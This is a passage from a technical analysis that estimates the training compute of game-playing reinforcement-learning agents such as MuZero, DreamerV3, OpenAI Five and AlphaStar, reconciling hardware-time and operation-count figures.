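The total is about 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP, with learning at 12 per cent of it, compared with 0.2 per cent for AlphaGo Zero.

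The hardware-time estimate at first looks incompatible with this. Google rates a third-generation TPU chip at 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at 40 per cent utilisation:

40 × 12 × 3,600 s × 1.23 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP

That is less than a fifth of the operation count, and assuming higher utilisation can't eliminate the difference. Even at full speed, eight chips could do only 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP in 12 hours, less than the learning alone required.

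The likely explanation is that a "TPU" here means more than one chip. Schrittwieser and colleagues used "third generation Google Cloud TPUs", which Google's cloud service rented in units of four chips with eight cores in total. *Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents* (2021) uses the word this way when it describes a small MuZero agent trained on "a single TPU" with eight cores. If DeepMind's 40 TPUs were four-chip units, the operation count implies a believable utilisation of 53 per cent. The better estimate for one Atari game is therefore 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

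The number of TPUs also varies between sources. DeepMind's own paper, the better authority, gives 40, while *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives 64 for the same 12 hours.

### Compute for Go

For Go, the paper leaves out both the training time and the number of practice games. The learning compute doesn't depend on either. In Go, the representation and dynamics functions each take about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP, because they work on the full 19 × 19 board, and each sample needs one run of the first and five of the second:

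3 × 6 × 1.4 × 10^10 × 2,048 × 1,000,000 ≈ 5.2 × 10^20 FLOP

Estimating MuZero's acting compute requires assuming how long self-play lasted or how many games it produced. AlphaZero's Go run (34 hours, 21 million games) is the natural basis for that assumption, since MuZero used most of the same settings.

| Assumption | Total for Go |
|---|---|
| 34 hours, one chip per TPU, 40% utilisation | 6 × 10^21 |
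| 34 hours, four chips per TPU, 40% utilisation | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| As many moves as AlphaZero's Go run | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| 59 hours, each TPU as fast as in the Atari runs | 6 × 10^22 |

The 59 hours in the last row is how long the 16 TPUs used for learning would need for a million updates at the speed of the Atari learners. Training is unlikely to have taken much longer. A 40-day run, like AlphaGo Zero's longer one, would bring the total to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, but it would mean that the learning TPUs ran at only 2 per cent of their peak speed.

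The first row is the least plausible, given the Atari evidence about what "a TPU" meant. A reasonable central estimate is about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the 4 × 10^22 that AlphaZero used to choose moves in Go. On the grading scale in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, this estimate would probably be "Likely", which allows a tenfold error in either direction.

### One name, two totals

Databases such as Epoch AI's give one training-compute figure per model, so the figure for MuZero must cover either a particular run or a sum of runs. Readers can tell which from its size. A figure of about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, for example, can only be for one Atari game. It matches the 40 TPUs running for 12 hours if each TPU is counted as one chip at about 24 per cent utilisation. Even for one Atari game, it is probably too low by a factor of nine.

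MuZero's Go run took about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's 3-day run. Because MuZero learned a model of the game, DeepMind didn't have to program the rules into the search, but there is no sign that this reduced the compute needed. As a figure for superhuman Go, 5 × 10^19 FLOP would be too low by a factor of about 700. It would wrongly imply that DeepMind had cut the compute required more than 500-fold since the 3-day run and had beaten even KataGo's efficiency by a factor of 40.

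The Atari figure also understates the Atari result, because each of the 57 games had its own agent:

57 × 4.5 × 10^20 ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Learning all 57 Atari games therefore took nearly as much training compute as learning Go. Someone arguing that strong agents take little compute to train can cite the smaller figure only for agents that each play a single Atari game.

### Cheaper agents with learned models

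Two later systems trained Atari agents on a few GPUs. In the table, the lower compute figure is a rough count of operations, and the higher one is an estimate from hardware time, assuming 40 per cent utilisation (own arithmetic).

| | Practice | Hardware | Time | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero, one Atari game | 400,000 frames | 4 GPUs | 7 hours | 7 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^18 |
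| DreamerV3, one Atari game | 200 million frames | 1 A100 GPU | 7.7 days | 1 × 10^19 to 8 × 10^19 |
| DreamerV3, Minecraft | 100 million steps | 1 A100 GPU | 8.9 days | 2 × 10^19 to 1 × 10^20 |

Ye and colleagues adapted MuZero to learn from two hours of play per game and called the result EfficientZero. They don't name their GPU, so the higher estimate of EfficientZero's training compute assumes a V100. Even that estimate is about a hundredth of MuZero's compute for one Atari game.

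EfficientZero also scored lower than MuZero. Its median score over 26 games was 109 per cent of the human tester's, and it beat the tester in 14 of them. It matched people who, like it, had about two hours to learn each game. MuZero's median over the full set of 57 games was 20 times the tester's score.

EfficientZero uses most of its compute to search old positions again. Before each update, it repeats the search on recorded positions with the latest network, which gives better targets than the original search did. A MuZero variant called Reanalyze works in a similar way. It reached a median of 731 per cent with a hundredth of the standard version's frames but still trained for 12 hours, so an agent that needs less practice doesn't necessarily need less compute.

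Ye and colleagues also trained the dynamics function to predict the hidden state that the representation function would produce from the next real frame, because rewards and values gave too weak a signal with so little play. Without this addition, EfficientZero's mean score fell from 194 to 88 per cent.

Hafner and colleagues took this further with DreamerV3, whose model learns to reconstruct the image itself. In their tests, most of the agent's performance depended on that reconstruction signal, which has nothing to do with the task. DreamerV3 doesn't search when it acts. It trains its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps inside the model, an approach that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calls background planning. The imagined steps account for most of the compute:

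1.5 million updates × 1,024 starting points × 15 steps ≈ 2.3 × 10^10 imagined steps

At two FLOP for each of the network's 200 million weights, those steps take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP. This estimate is rough because the program skips its image-processing layers when imagining, but those layers do more arithmetic per weight when it does use them.

Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 outperforms MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation, but they compare it with MuZero limited to the same 200 million frames. The full MuZero run used 100 times as many frames and scored far higher in some games. In Ms. Pac-Man it scored about 243,000, against 24,000 for DreamerV3, under slightly different test conditions. DreamerV3 shows that a single GPU can train an agent to score well above the human tester in many games, but it doesn't reproduce MuZero's best results.

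DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, an open-world game where getting a diamond means collecting or crafting eleven other kinds of item first. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. The agent receives a 64 × 64 image and a list of what it carries, and earns one point for each new item on the way. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, with no human examples. An earlier agent, VPT, learned from recordings of people playing and then used 720 GPUs for nine days to reach diamonds.

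This was a first for learning from scratch, but by the end of training the agents got a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of episodes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), which replaces part of the network with a Transformer, suggests that DreamerV3 may be bad at remembering over long stretches. DreamerV3 remains a standard reference for agents of this kind, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats it as representative. DreamerV3's Minecraft run is a better test than Atari of what an agent can do with little compute, because it requires a longer chain of steps than most Atari games do. About 10^20 FLOP or less was enough for occasional success in Minecraft.

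## OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Each hero's decision takes a single pass through a neural network, without the search that AlphaGo Zero and MuZero use. Its developers put its training compute at about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, but that figure covers only the weight updates. They later trained a stronger agent from scratch with about a fifth as much compute, which gives a rare measure of how much more compute it takes to develop a training method than to repeat it.

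### Dota 2 as a control problem

Two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience. A team sees only the areas near its own units, so it has to guess what its opponents are doing elsewhere.

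The game runs at 30 frames per second for about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five chooses an action on every fourth frame:

45 × 60 × 30 / 4 ≈ 20,000 decisions per hero

That is about a hundred times as many as in a game of Go. Chan and colleagues found that a Dota hero has on average 8,000 to 80,000 actions to choose from, depending on the hero, compared with about 250 in Go. Most of that variety comes from combining about eight basic commands, such as "attack" or "move", with many targets.

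The agent receives about 16,000 numbers describing positions, health, items and so on, rather than screen images, because rendering the screen in every training game would have multiplied the compute many times over. Hand-written rules controlled item purchases, the order in which heroes learned abilities, and the courier that delivers purchases. The compute total therefore covers learning to fight and plan, but not learning to interpret images or buy items.

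### The network

Because much of the map is hidden, the agent needs a memory. It uses a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each decision to the next. The main layer is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common design for keeping information over many steps. The network has 158,502,815 weights, 84 per cent of them in the LSTM. Each hero has its own copy of the network, with the same weights but a separate memory and an input that identifies the hero.

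At two FLOP per weight, one team's decisions over an entire game take:

2 × 1.585 × 10^8 × 5 × 20,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP

AlphaGo Zero's larger version used about 5.3 × 10^13 FLOP to choose a single move in its practice games. (These and the other conversions in this section are own arithmetic.)

### The shaped reward

If winning were the only reward, the agent would have to learn from a single win or loss which of its 20,000 decisions mattered. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards for events that usually help the agent win. The team chose these rewards at the start of the project, based on its knowledge of the game, and changed them little afterwards.

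| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 to every hero on the team |
| Destroying a defensive tower | 2.25 to 4.5 to every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit |
| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |

A kill also brings gold and experience, so the penalty for it only keeps the total reward from getting too large. The developers also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so that one team could gain only at the other's expense. Heroes earn far more late in a game, so the developers scaled down every reward except the one for winning by 40 per cent for each ten minutes played.

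A setting called team spirit (τ) controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn nothing, so the team average is 2. With τ = 0.3, the hero gets 7.6 and each teammate gets 0.6. The developers kept τ low at first so that each hero got a clear signal about its own fighting. They later raised it to 1, which splits every reward equally.

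Reward shaping saved a lot of compute. In a small test with rewards only for winning and losing, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently, but needed much more practice. When OpenAI (2018) ran a similar test on its earlier one-against-one agent, training without shaping was about ten times slower and produced a weaker agent. As with KataGo's Go-specific features, human knowledge of the game replaced some of the compute.

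### Proximal policy optimisation

The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had introduced two years earlier. It works in a cycle:

1. The current policy plays. The system records each action it takes and the probability it gave to that action.
2. For each action, the system estimates an advantage, A, which is how much better things went than expected. The expectation comes from a value output, which here predicts future reward.
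3. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits.
4. The updated policy plays, and the cycle starts again.

In its simplest form, the advantage looks one step ahead:

A = reward + γ × value of next state − value of current state

If the current state has a value of 3.0, the hero earns a reward of 0.5, and the next state has a value of 3.5, then A is about 1.0. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. OpenAI Five adds up these differences over the steps that follow, giving less weight to later ones.

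The limits in step 3 are what set PPO apart from simpler methods. A few lucky games can make a poor action look good, and a large update based on them can ruin the policy. PPO therefore maximises:

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

The ratio is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" restricts it to between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the policy gave an action a probability of 0.10 and the advantage is 2. Raising the probability to 0.12 makes the ratio 1.2 and the objective 2.4. Raising it to 0.15 makes the ratio 1.5, but the objective stays at 2.4, so the larger change gains nothing. If the advantage is −2 and the probability rises to 0.15, the objective falls to −3.0, because clipping doesn't limit the penalty for a bad change.

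Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with clipping averaged 0.82, while the version without it averaged −0.39, worse than random. PPO became one of the most popular algorithms of its type, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it as a starting point for work on language models.

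PPO needs a constant supply of new games because it learns properly only from the current policy's play. In tests on early training, Chan and colleagues found that using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that data only a few minutes out of date also slowed it considerably. They therefore aimed to use each sample about once. A full game could take two hours, so they had the game machines send in data after about every 30 seconds of play.

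The agent played 80 per cent of its games against its current self and 20 per cent against older versions, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat them. Unlike AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, it did not imitate human games. By April 2019 it had accumulated about 45,000 years of play, according to OpenAI (2019).

### Matches and restrictions

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two games to top players at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says that OpenAI Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match.

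A few days later, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five online for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 per cent. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, often because they were losing. Excluding the abandoned games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten times, so that team may have found a weakness it could keep exploiting.

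The match against OG and the public games used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items that let a player control several units at once. These restrictions reduced the variety of situations the agent had to adapt to and leave the compute needed for the full game unknown. In a small experiment, training with 80 heroes was only about 20 per cent slower than with 17, and Chan and colleagues suggest that a full run might need about 20 per cent more time.

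OpenAI's attempt to add heroes went less well. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the agent played the new ones at about the level of the top 5 per cent of players, and it wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level before the OG match. This attempt is probably a better guide than the experiment, which covered only early training and tested the agents on just five heroes.

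The method of choosing heroes also relied on the small pool. For the match against OG, a program picked them by comparing the agent's predicted chance of winning for all 4.9 million possible pairings of teams. With 117 heroes there would be about 2 × 10^16 pairings, far too many to check.

### What the published totals cover

Chan and colleagues counted operations with a software tool. It measured the FLOP in one weight update on one GPU, and they multiplied this by the number of GPUs and updates in each stage of the run. They give two totals, one for OpenAI Five when it played OG and one for Rerun, the agent they later trained from scratch:

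770 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP

150 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

Rerun's total is easy to check, because its network and batch size stayed fixed. It went through at least 56,000 versions. Each version took 32 updates, and each update used 983,040 time steps with five heroes in each:

3 × 2 × 1.585 × 10^8 × 5 × 983,040 × 32 × 56,000 ≈ 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about two-thirds of the published figure. A count based on weights should come out low here, because the network applies the same small sets of weights to each of 189 units on the map.

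Both published totals leave out the compute used to choose actions. Acting takes one forward pass and learning takes the equivalent of three, so acting adds about a third to the total if the system uses each sample once. Games against older versions raise this to about 37 per cent, assuming that the system learned only from the current version's side. Acting occupied about as many GPUs as the updates did, so the true totals could be close to double if those GPUs ran as fast, but they probably ran much slower because they handled only about 60 observations at a time.

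| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates (published) | 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Choosing actions (estimated) | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Total | about 9 × 10^22 FLOP | about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| GPUs updating weights | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
| CPUs running games | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 |
| Training time | 180 days over ten months | about two months |

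The estimate for OpenAI Five is rougher because the average number of times each sample was used varied from 0.8 to 2.7 during the run. Its estimated total training compute therefore ranges from 7.6 × 10^22 to 9.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

The training compute figures also leave out simulation. One frame of Dota 2 takes milliseconds to compute, compared with nanoseconds for a position in chess or Go. Running the games took about 2.8 million CPU-days for Rerun and between 14 and 31 million for OpenAI Five. Nobody has published a reliable conversion of these CPU-days into FLOP.

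### Carrying the network into a changed game

During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, Dota 2's publisher released new versions with different rules, and OpenAI gave the agent more information and more actions. Such changes usually require training from scratch. To avoid this, the team developed "surgery", a way of modifying a trained network without losing its skill.

Adding a new input is the simplest case. Suppose a unit in the network computes 0.5 × health + 0.2 × gold, and the developers want to add the time until new creeps appear. They give the new input a weight of zero:

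0.5 × health + 0.2 × gold + 0 × time

The new weight starts at zero, so the output doesn't change and the agent plays exactly as well as before. Training then moves the weight away from zero if the information is useful. New units inside an ordinary layer get random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so they don't affect later layers at first.

This didn't work for the LSTM, where each unit's output feeds back into the others. When the developers doubled its size in August 2018, taking the network from 44 million to 157 million weights, they gave the new weights small random values. They chose the largest values that didn't noticeably hurt the agent's play.

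When OpenAI added new actions, it first enabled them in a small share of training games and gradually raised the share to 100 per cent. Without this step, the agent would use a new action badly at first and change the rest of its strategy to compensate. The method had no good way to remove inputs, so the final network still received some obsolete ones, fixed at constant values.

The team performed more than twenty surgeries, though *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (2019), a paper on the method, counts 18 major ones. The last of these adapted the agent to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG, far too late to train a new agent.

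### Finding the recipe and repeating it

After the match, the developers wanted to know how much extra training these changes had required. Between May and July 2019 they trained Rerun with the final version of the game, the network and the code. It passed the rating of the version that beat OG between its 33rd and 42nd day of training, and eventually won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Chan and colleagues report no matches between Rerun and professionals, so its strength is clear only against other agents.

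Rerun used about 20 per cent of OpenAI Five's compute. Most of the difference came from development, when the team trained a smaller network on older rules for months and experimented with settings in the middle of the run, reversing some of the changes. OpenAI Five had used about 100 petaflop/s-days when it lost at The International. Rerun needed at most about 150 petaflop/s-days to surpass the agent that beat the champions.

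Surgery was still worthwhile, because restarting training after each of twenty changes would have taken about 3,000 petaflop/s-days and 40 months if each run had matched Rerun's compute and duration. Chan and colleagues concede that they would have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. Surgery may also have limited the agent's skill, since OpenAI Five levelled off below the strength that Rerun reached.

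Developing OpenAI Five took more than 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. That total covers only the run that began on 30 June 2018, so it leaves out the version that had beaten amateur teams earlier that month, the one-against-one agents, and many small tests. Finding the training setup therefore took at least five times as much compute as repeating the training with it. Published totals for language models normally cover only the final training run, so the fair comparison is with Rerun's 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

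*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of skill in image recognition halved about every 16 months, and lists Dota among the tasks where it fell faster. If the paper's Dota figure compares OpenAI Five with Rerun, much of the fall came from the developers already knowing what to build rather than from a better learning algorithm, since both agents learned with PPO.

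When the developers repeated the training with every item available from the start, the Divine Rapier made the agents worse as they began to use it. A hero who dies drops this item, and the enemy can pick it up. OpenAI Five had never had this problem, possibly because the developers had added the Rapier only after raising team spirit to 1. When they repeated the experiment without the Rapier, the agents kept improving.

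Rerun could have been trained with less compute. The developers used large batches to finish sooner, but in early training a batch eight times larger made learning only about 2.5 times faster. At that rate, training with the smaller batches would have taken about five months instead of two but used less than a third of the compute, or about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for the weight updates. Chan and colleagues suspect that large batches help more later in training, so the real saving would probably have been smaller.

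## AlphaStar

AlphaStar, which DeepMind described in October 2019, plays the strategy game StarCraft II at Grandmaster level, the top tier of the game's public ladder. It first learned to imitate human players and then improved by playing in a league of agents, most of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Training the league took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, since other details in DeepMind's paper show that a "TPU" there is a board of four chips. If it were a single chip, the figure would be about 6 × 10^22.

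### The game and the limits on play

Two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, build an army and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and strategies. A game lasts about ten minutes, both sides act at once, and neither can see enemy units that are far from its own.

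An action combines a command, any subset of the player's units, a target and the time to wait before looking at the game again. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) puts the number of possible choices at about 10^26 per step. AlphaStar uses no search-based planning (*AI and Wargaming*, 2020), so like OpenAI Five it acts directly on its network's output. The network has 139 million weights, of which only 55 million are needed for playing.

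A computer could win at StarCraft partly by being faster than any human hand, so DeepMind restricted AlphaStar in consultation with professional players:

- It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds.
- It had to move a camera around the map, and saw less detail outside the camera's view.
- In matches against people, it acted about 110 milliseconds after the frame it was reacting to. It also chose when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later.

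AlphaStar averaged slightly more effective actions per minute than human players, but its peaks were much lower than theirs. The camera made the game harder. Agents trained only by imitation beat the game's built-in "elite" bot 87 per cent of the time with the camera and 96 per cent without it. The cap on actions barely hurt performance, and doubling it made the agent weaker in a small training test. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent refined its small-scale fighting instead of learning a range of strategies.

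### Learning from human games

DeepMind started with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. For each race, it trained a network to predict what the human player did at every step, then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. Imitation alone produced agents that ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

The agent then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The human games still influenced training in two ways. The agent received a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In some games, it also received extra reward for following an opening and a mix of units taken from a human game.

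These measures were meant to help the agent explore. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use air units badly at first and lose, so training will discourage it from building them again. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build an air force and use it well, but human games already contain such sequences.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect in shorter training runs on one map, with Protoss playing Protoss:

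| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts rates 0 and the game's "very easy" bot rates 418, so the agent without human data had learned almost nothing useful. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) concludes that there was "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge. The test doesn't quite establish that, because it stopped after 10^10 steps, which one agent in the full league completed in a little over two days (own arithmetic), and nobody has reported what 44 days without human data would produce. AlphaStar's compute total is therefore the compute used to reach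 Grandmaster level with human help. The compute needed to get there from scratch is unknown but presumably higher.

AlphaStar's learning algorithm also differs from OpenAI Five's. Each agent learned from its recorded games twice, so some of the data came from an older version of its policy, and the algorithm had to correct for the mismatch. One new component, the upgoing policy update, deals with good moves in lost games. Suppose an agent launches a strong attack, then blunders and loses. The final result of −1 would count against the attack. The upgoing update follows the actual course of the game only while it goes at least as well as expected. At the blunder, it substitutes the value estimated for that point, say 0.4, so the attack still gets credit.

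### The league

In simple self-play, an agent plays only its current self. This works well in Go but can lead to cycles in StarCraft, where many strategies beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and at each stage forgets how to beat its earlier strategies.

The usual remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent plays a random mixture of all its past versions. DeepMind found this too weak as well, partly because most of those games are easy wins that teach nothing. AlphaStar's version gives more games to harder opponents. The chance of meeting opponent B is proportional to:

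(1 − chance of beating B)^p

In an invented example, p is 2 and an agent beats its three past opponents 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. The opponents' weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of its games.

The league had twelve agents in training at once, four for each race:

| Type | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
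| Main agents | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% old main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | The current main agents, or older versions when those are too strong | Each time a copy joins the league |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | 25% chance each time a copy joins |

Each agent regularly added a frozen copy of itself to the league. The main agents had to beat every player in the league, while a main exploiter only had to find a strategy that the main agents handled badly, such as an early rush, even if any other opponent would stop it easily. Once a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or reached its time limit, its copy joined the league and it started again from the imitation network. The main agents then played against that copy and had to learn to counter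 it. League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

In tests, simple self-play produced a strong agent that forgot how to beat some of its past versions. It was rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an agent that also trained against past versions, but its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the other agent. Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it further to 1,824.

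In the Protoss games, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

### Results on the public ladder

DeepMind ran AlphaStar under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service. Opponents had agreed to the experiment but didn't know when they were facing AlphaStar. The final version played 30 games with each race.

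| Race | Rating | Players ranked below it | Wins in 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 |

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster with all three races and, overall, rated above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Its percentiles with each race imply that between about 60 and 220 of those players rated higher. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who advised DeepMind, had a rating of about 6,334, higher than AlphaStar's with any race. AlphaStar was therefore an expert player but, unlike AlphaGo Zero, not a superhuman one.

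Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder also didn't test how AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly to look for a weakness. Grzegorz Komincz, another professional, told DeepMind that he could still spot some weaknesses.

A preliminary version had won all ten games against Wünsch and Komincz in December 2018, but under easier conditions. It played one race on one map, saw the map without using a camera and could act more often. Wünsch wasn't playing his usual race, and Komincz won a later game against a prototype that used a camera.

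### Chip or board

Vinyals and colleagues state that each of the twelve agents trained on "32 third-generation tensor processing units" for 44 days. That gives:

12 × 32 × 44 × 86,400 s ≈ 1.46 × 10^9 TPU-seconds

The next step depends on what a TPU is. Alex Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, took it to be a board with a peak of 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s and assumed 33 per cent utilisation. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* gives a peak of 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s for one chip. The two readings lead to:

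Board: 1.46 × 10^9 × 4.2 × 10^14 × 0.33 ≈ 2.02 × 10^23 FLOP

Chip: 1.46 × 10^9 × 1.23 × 10^14 × 0.33 ≈ 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP

The total varies by a factor of 3.4 depending on how one ambiguous word is read. In a later comment on Lyzhov's post, Robi Rahman corrected the figure to 6 × 10^22, saying that Lyzhov had mixed up chips and boards.

The correction is almost certainly wrong. In their description of the infrastructure, Vinyals and colleagues report that each agent used 16 TPU devices with eight cores each to choose actions, and a separate group of 128 cores to update the weights:

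16 × 8 + 128 = 256 cores = 32 × 8

DeepMind's "TPU" was a four-chip board, as it probably was for MuZero, so the league ran on 1,536 chips. Each third-generation chip has two cores, which gives a board eight cores and 32 boards exactly the 256 cores described. Thirty-two single chips would have only 64 cores, half of what the weight updates alone used.

Writers used the word "chip" loosely at the time. The Register's *Meet TPU 3.0* (2018) described a "device" as having four chips. Its report on AlphaStar, *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019), counted 384 units of eight cores each, then called them "384 TPU v3 chips". *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also refers to chips but uses Google's price of $8 an hour for an eight-core device. The 2019 report and the 2022 paper both give a rental cost of $3,244,032, which is right for four-chip boards. For single chips, at a quarter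 of the price, it would be about $811,000.

Epoch AI lists AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches neither reading at 33 per cent utilisation, and its table doesn't show how it calculated the figure. The hardware column lists 384 units. It evidently counts chips, because it lists 1,024 for Meena, a Google chatbot that Lyzhov says trained on 2,048 cores of the same generation. AlphaStar's entry should therefore be 1,536. Epoch's compute figure would require 61 per cent utilisation on 384 chips, which is high, but only 15 per cent on 1,536. The figure is within a factor of two of Lyzhov's.

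The same table can't be used to rank AlphaStar against the other agents because its figures don't all cover the same computation. Its figure for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, is close to the earlier count for weight updates alone, but its figure for AlphaStar is far too large to leave out the computation used to choose actions.

### How hard the chips worked

Because each TPU was a board of four chips, the main remaining uncertainty is utilisation. Google now lists figures that give four chips a combined peak of 4.92 × 10^14 FLOP/s, somewhat more than Lyzhov assumed. Using that peak, total training compute is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP at 15 per cent utilisation, 2.4 × 10^23 at 33 per cent and 2.9 × 10^23 at 40 per cent.

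An operation count would be better, but the number of weights is a poor guide to AlphaStar's arithmetic. The part of the system that updated one agent's weights processed about 50,000 steps a second. Counting two FLOP per weight and three passes:

3 × 2 × 1.39 × 10^8 × 50,000 ≈ 4.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s

That is 0.5 per cent of the peak speed of the 64 chips involved. The true figure must be much higher, because AlphaStar's network, like OpenAI Five's, reuses weights for every unit, and a game can have hundreds of units. But reaching 33 per cent utilisation would take about 60 times as much arithmetic as the number of weights implies. This is possible, but it makes an overestimate more likely than an underestimate. Lyzhov's 2 × 10^23 is a reasonable central figure, with a plausible range of 1 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^23.

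A much larger estimate of 2.4 × 10^24 also circulated online. It relied on the preliminary version, for which DeepMind had reported 14 days of training with 16 TPUs per agent. It assumed that the number of agents in training grew to 600 and averaged half that over the 14 days. Lyzhov replied that most of the 600 were probably frozen copies.

AlphaStar's final league produced almost 900 players from twelve agents in training. A main agent added a copy of itself every 2 × 10^9 steps, or about every 11 hours at 50,000 steps a second. In the published results, the 40th copy appeared on day 20, which works out to one every 12 hours. The close match between the two rates confirms that the agents trained more or less without a break.

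### What each part took

The hardware was the same for every agent, so the total divides evenly. (The table uses Lyzhov's assumptions, and the division is own arithmetic.)

| Part of training | Compute |
|---|---|
| Whole league | 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Nine exploiters | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Three main agents | 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| One agent | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Imitation, if training went through the games ten times | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP |
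| Running the game | 2.2 million core-days, not converted |

Three-quarters of the compute went to training agents that never played on the ladder. Each main agent needed these exploiters to practise against, so this method could not have produced a Grandmaster with only the 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP used to train one agent. The four agents of a single race took 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, but they trained against players of all three races, so that figure also omits some of the compute they depended on.

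Half of each agent's chips chose actions and half updated weights. AlphaStar's total covers both, while OpenAI's published figure for OpenAI Five leaves out the compute used to choose actions. AlphaStar took about twice as much compute as OpenAI Five, which used an estimated 9 × 10^22 FLOP with actions included.

DeepMind didn't publish the hardware or the duration of the imitation stage, so its figure is a rough guess. A ten-minute game with a decision every 370 milliseconds has about 1,600 decisions per player:

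971,000 × 2 × 1,600 ≈ 3.1 × 10^9 steps

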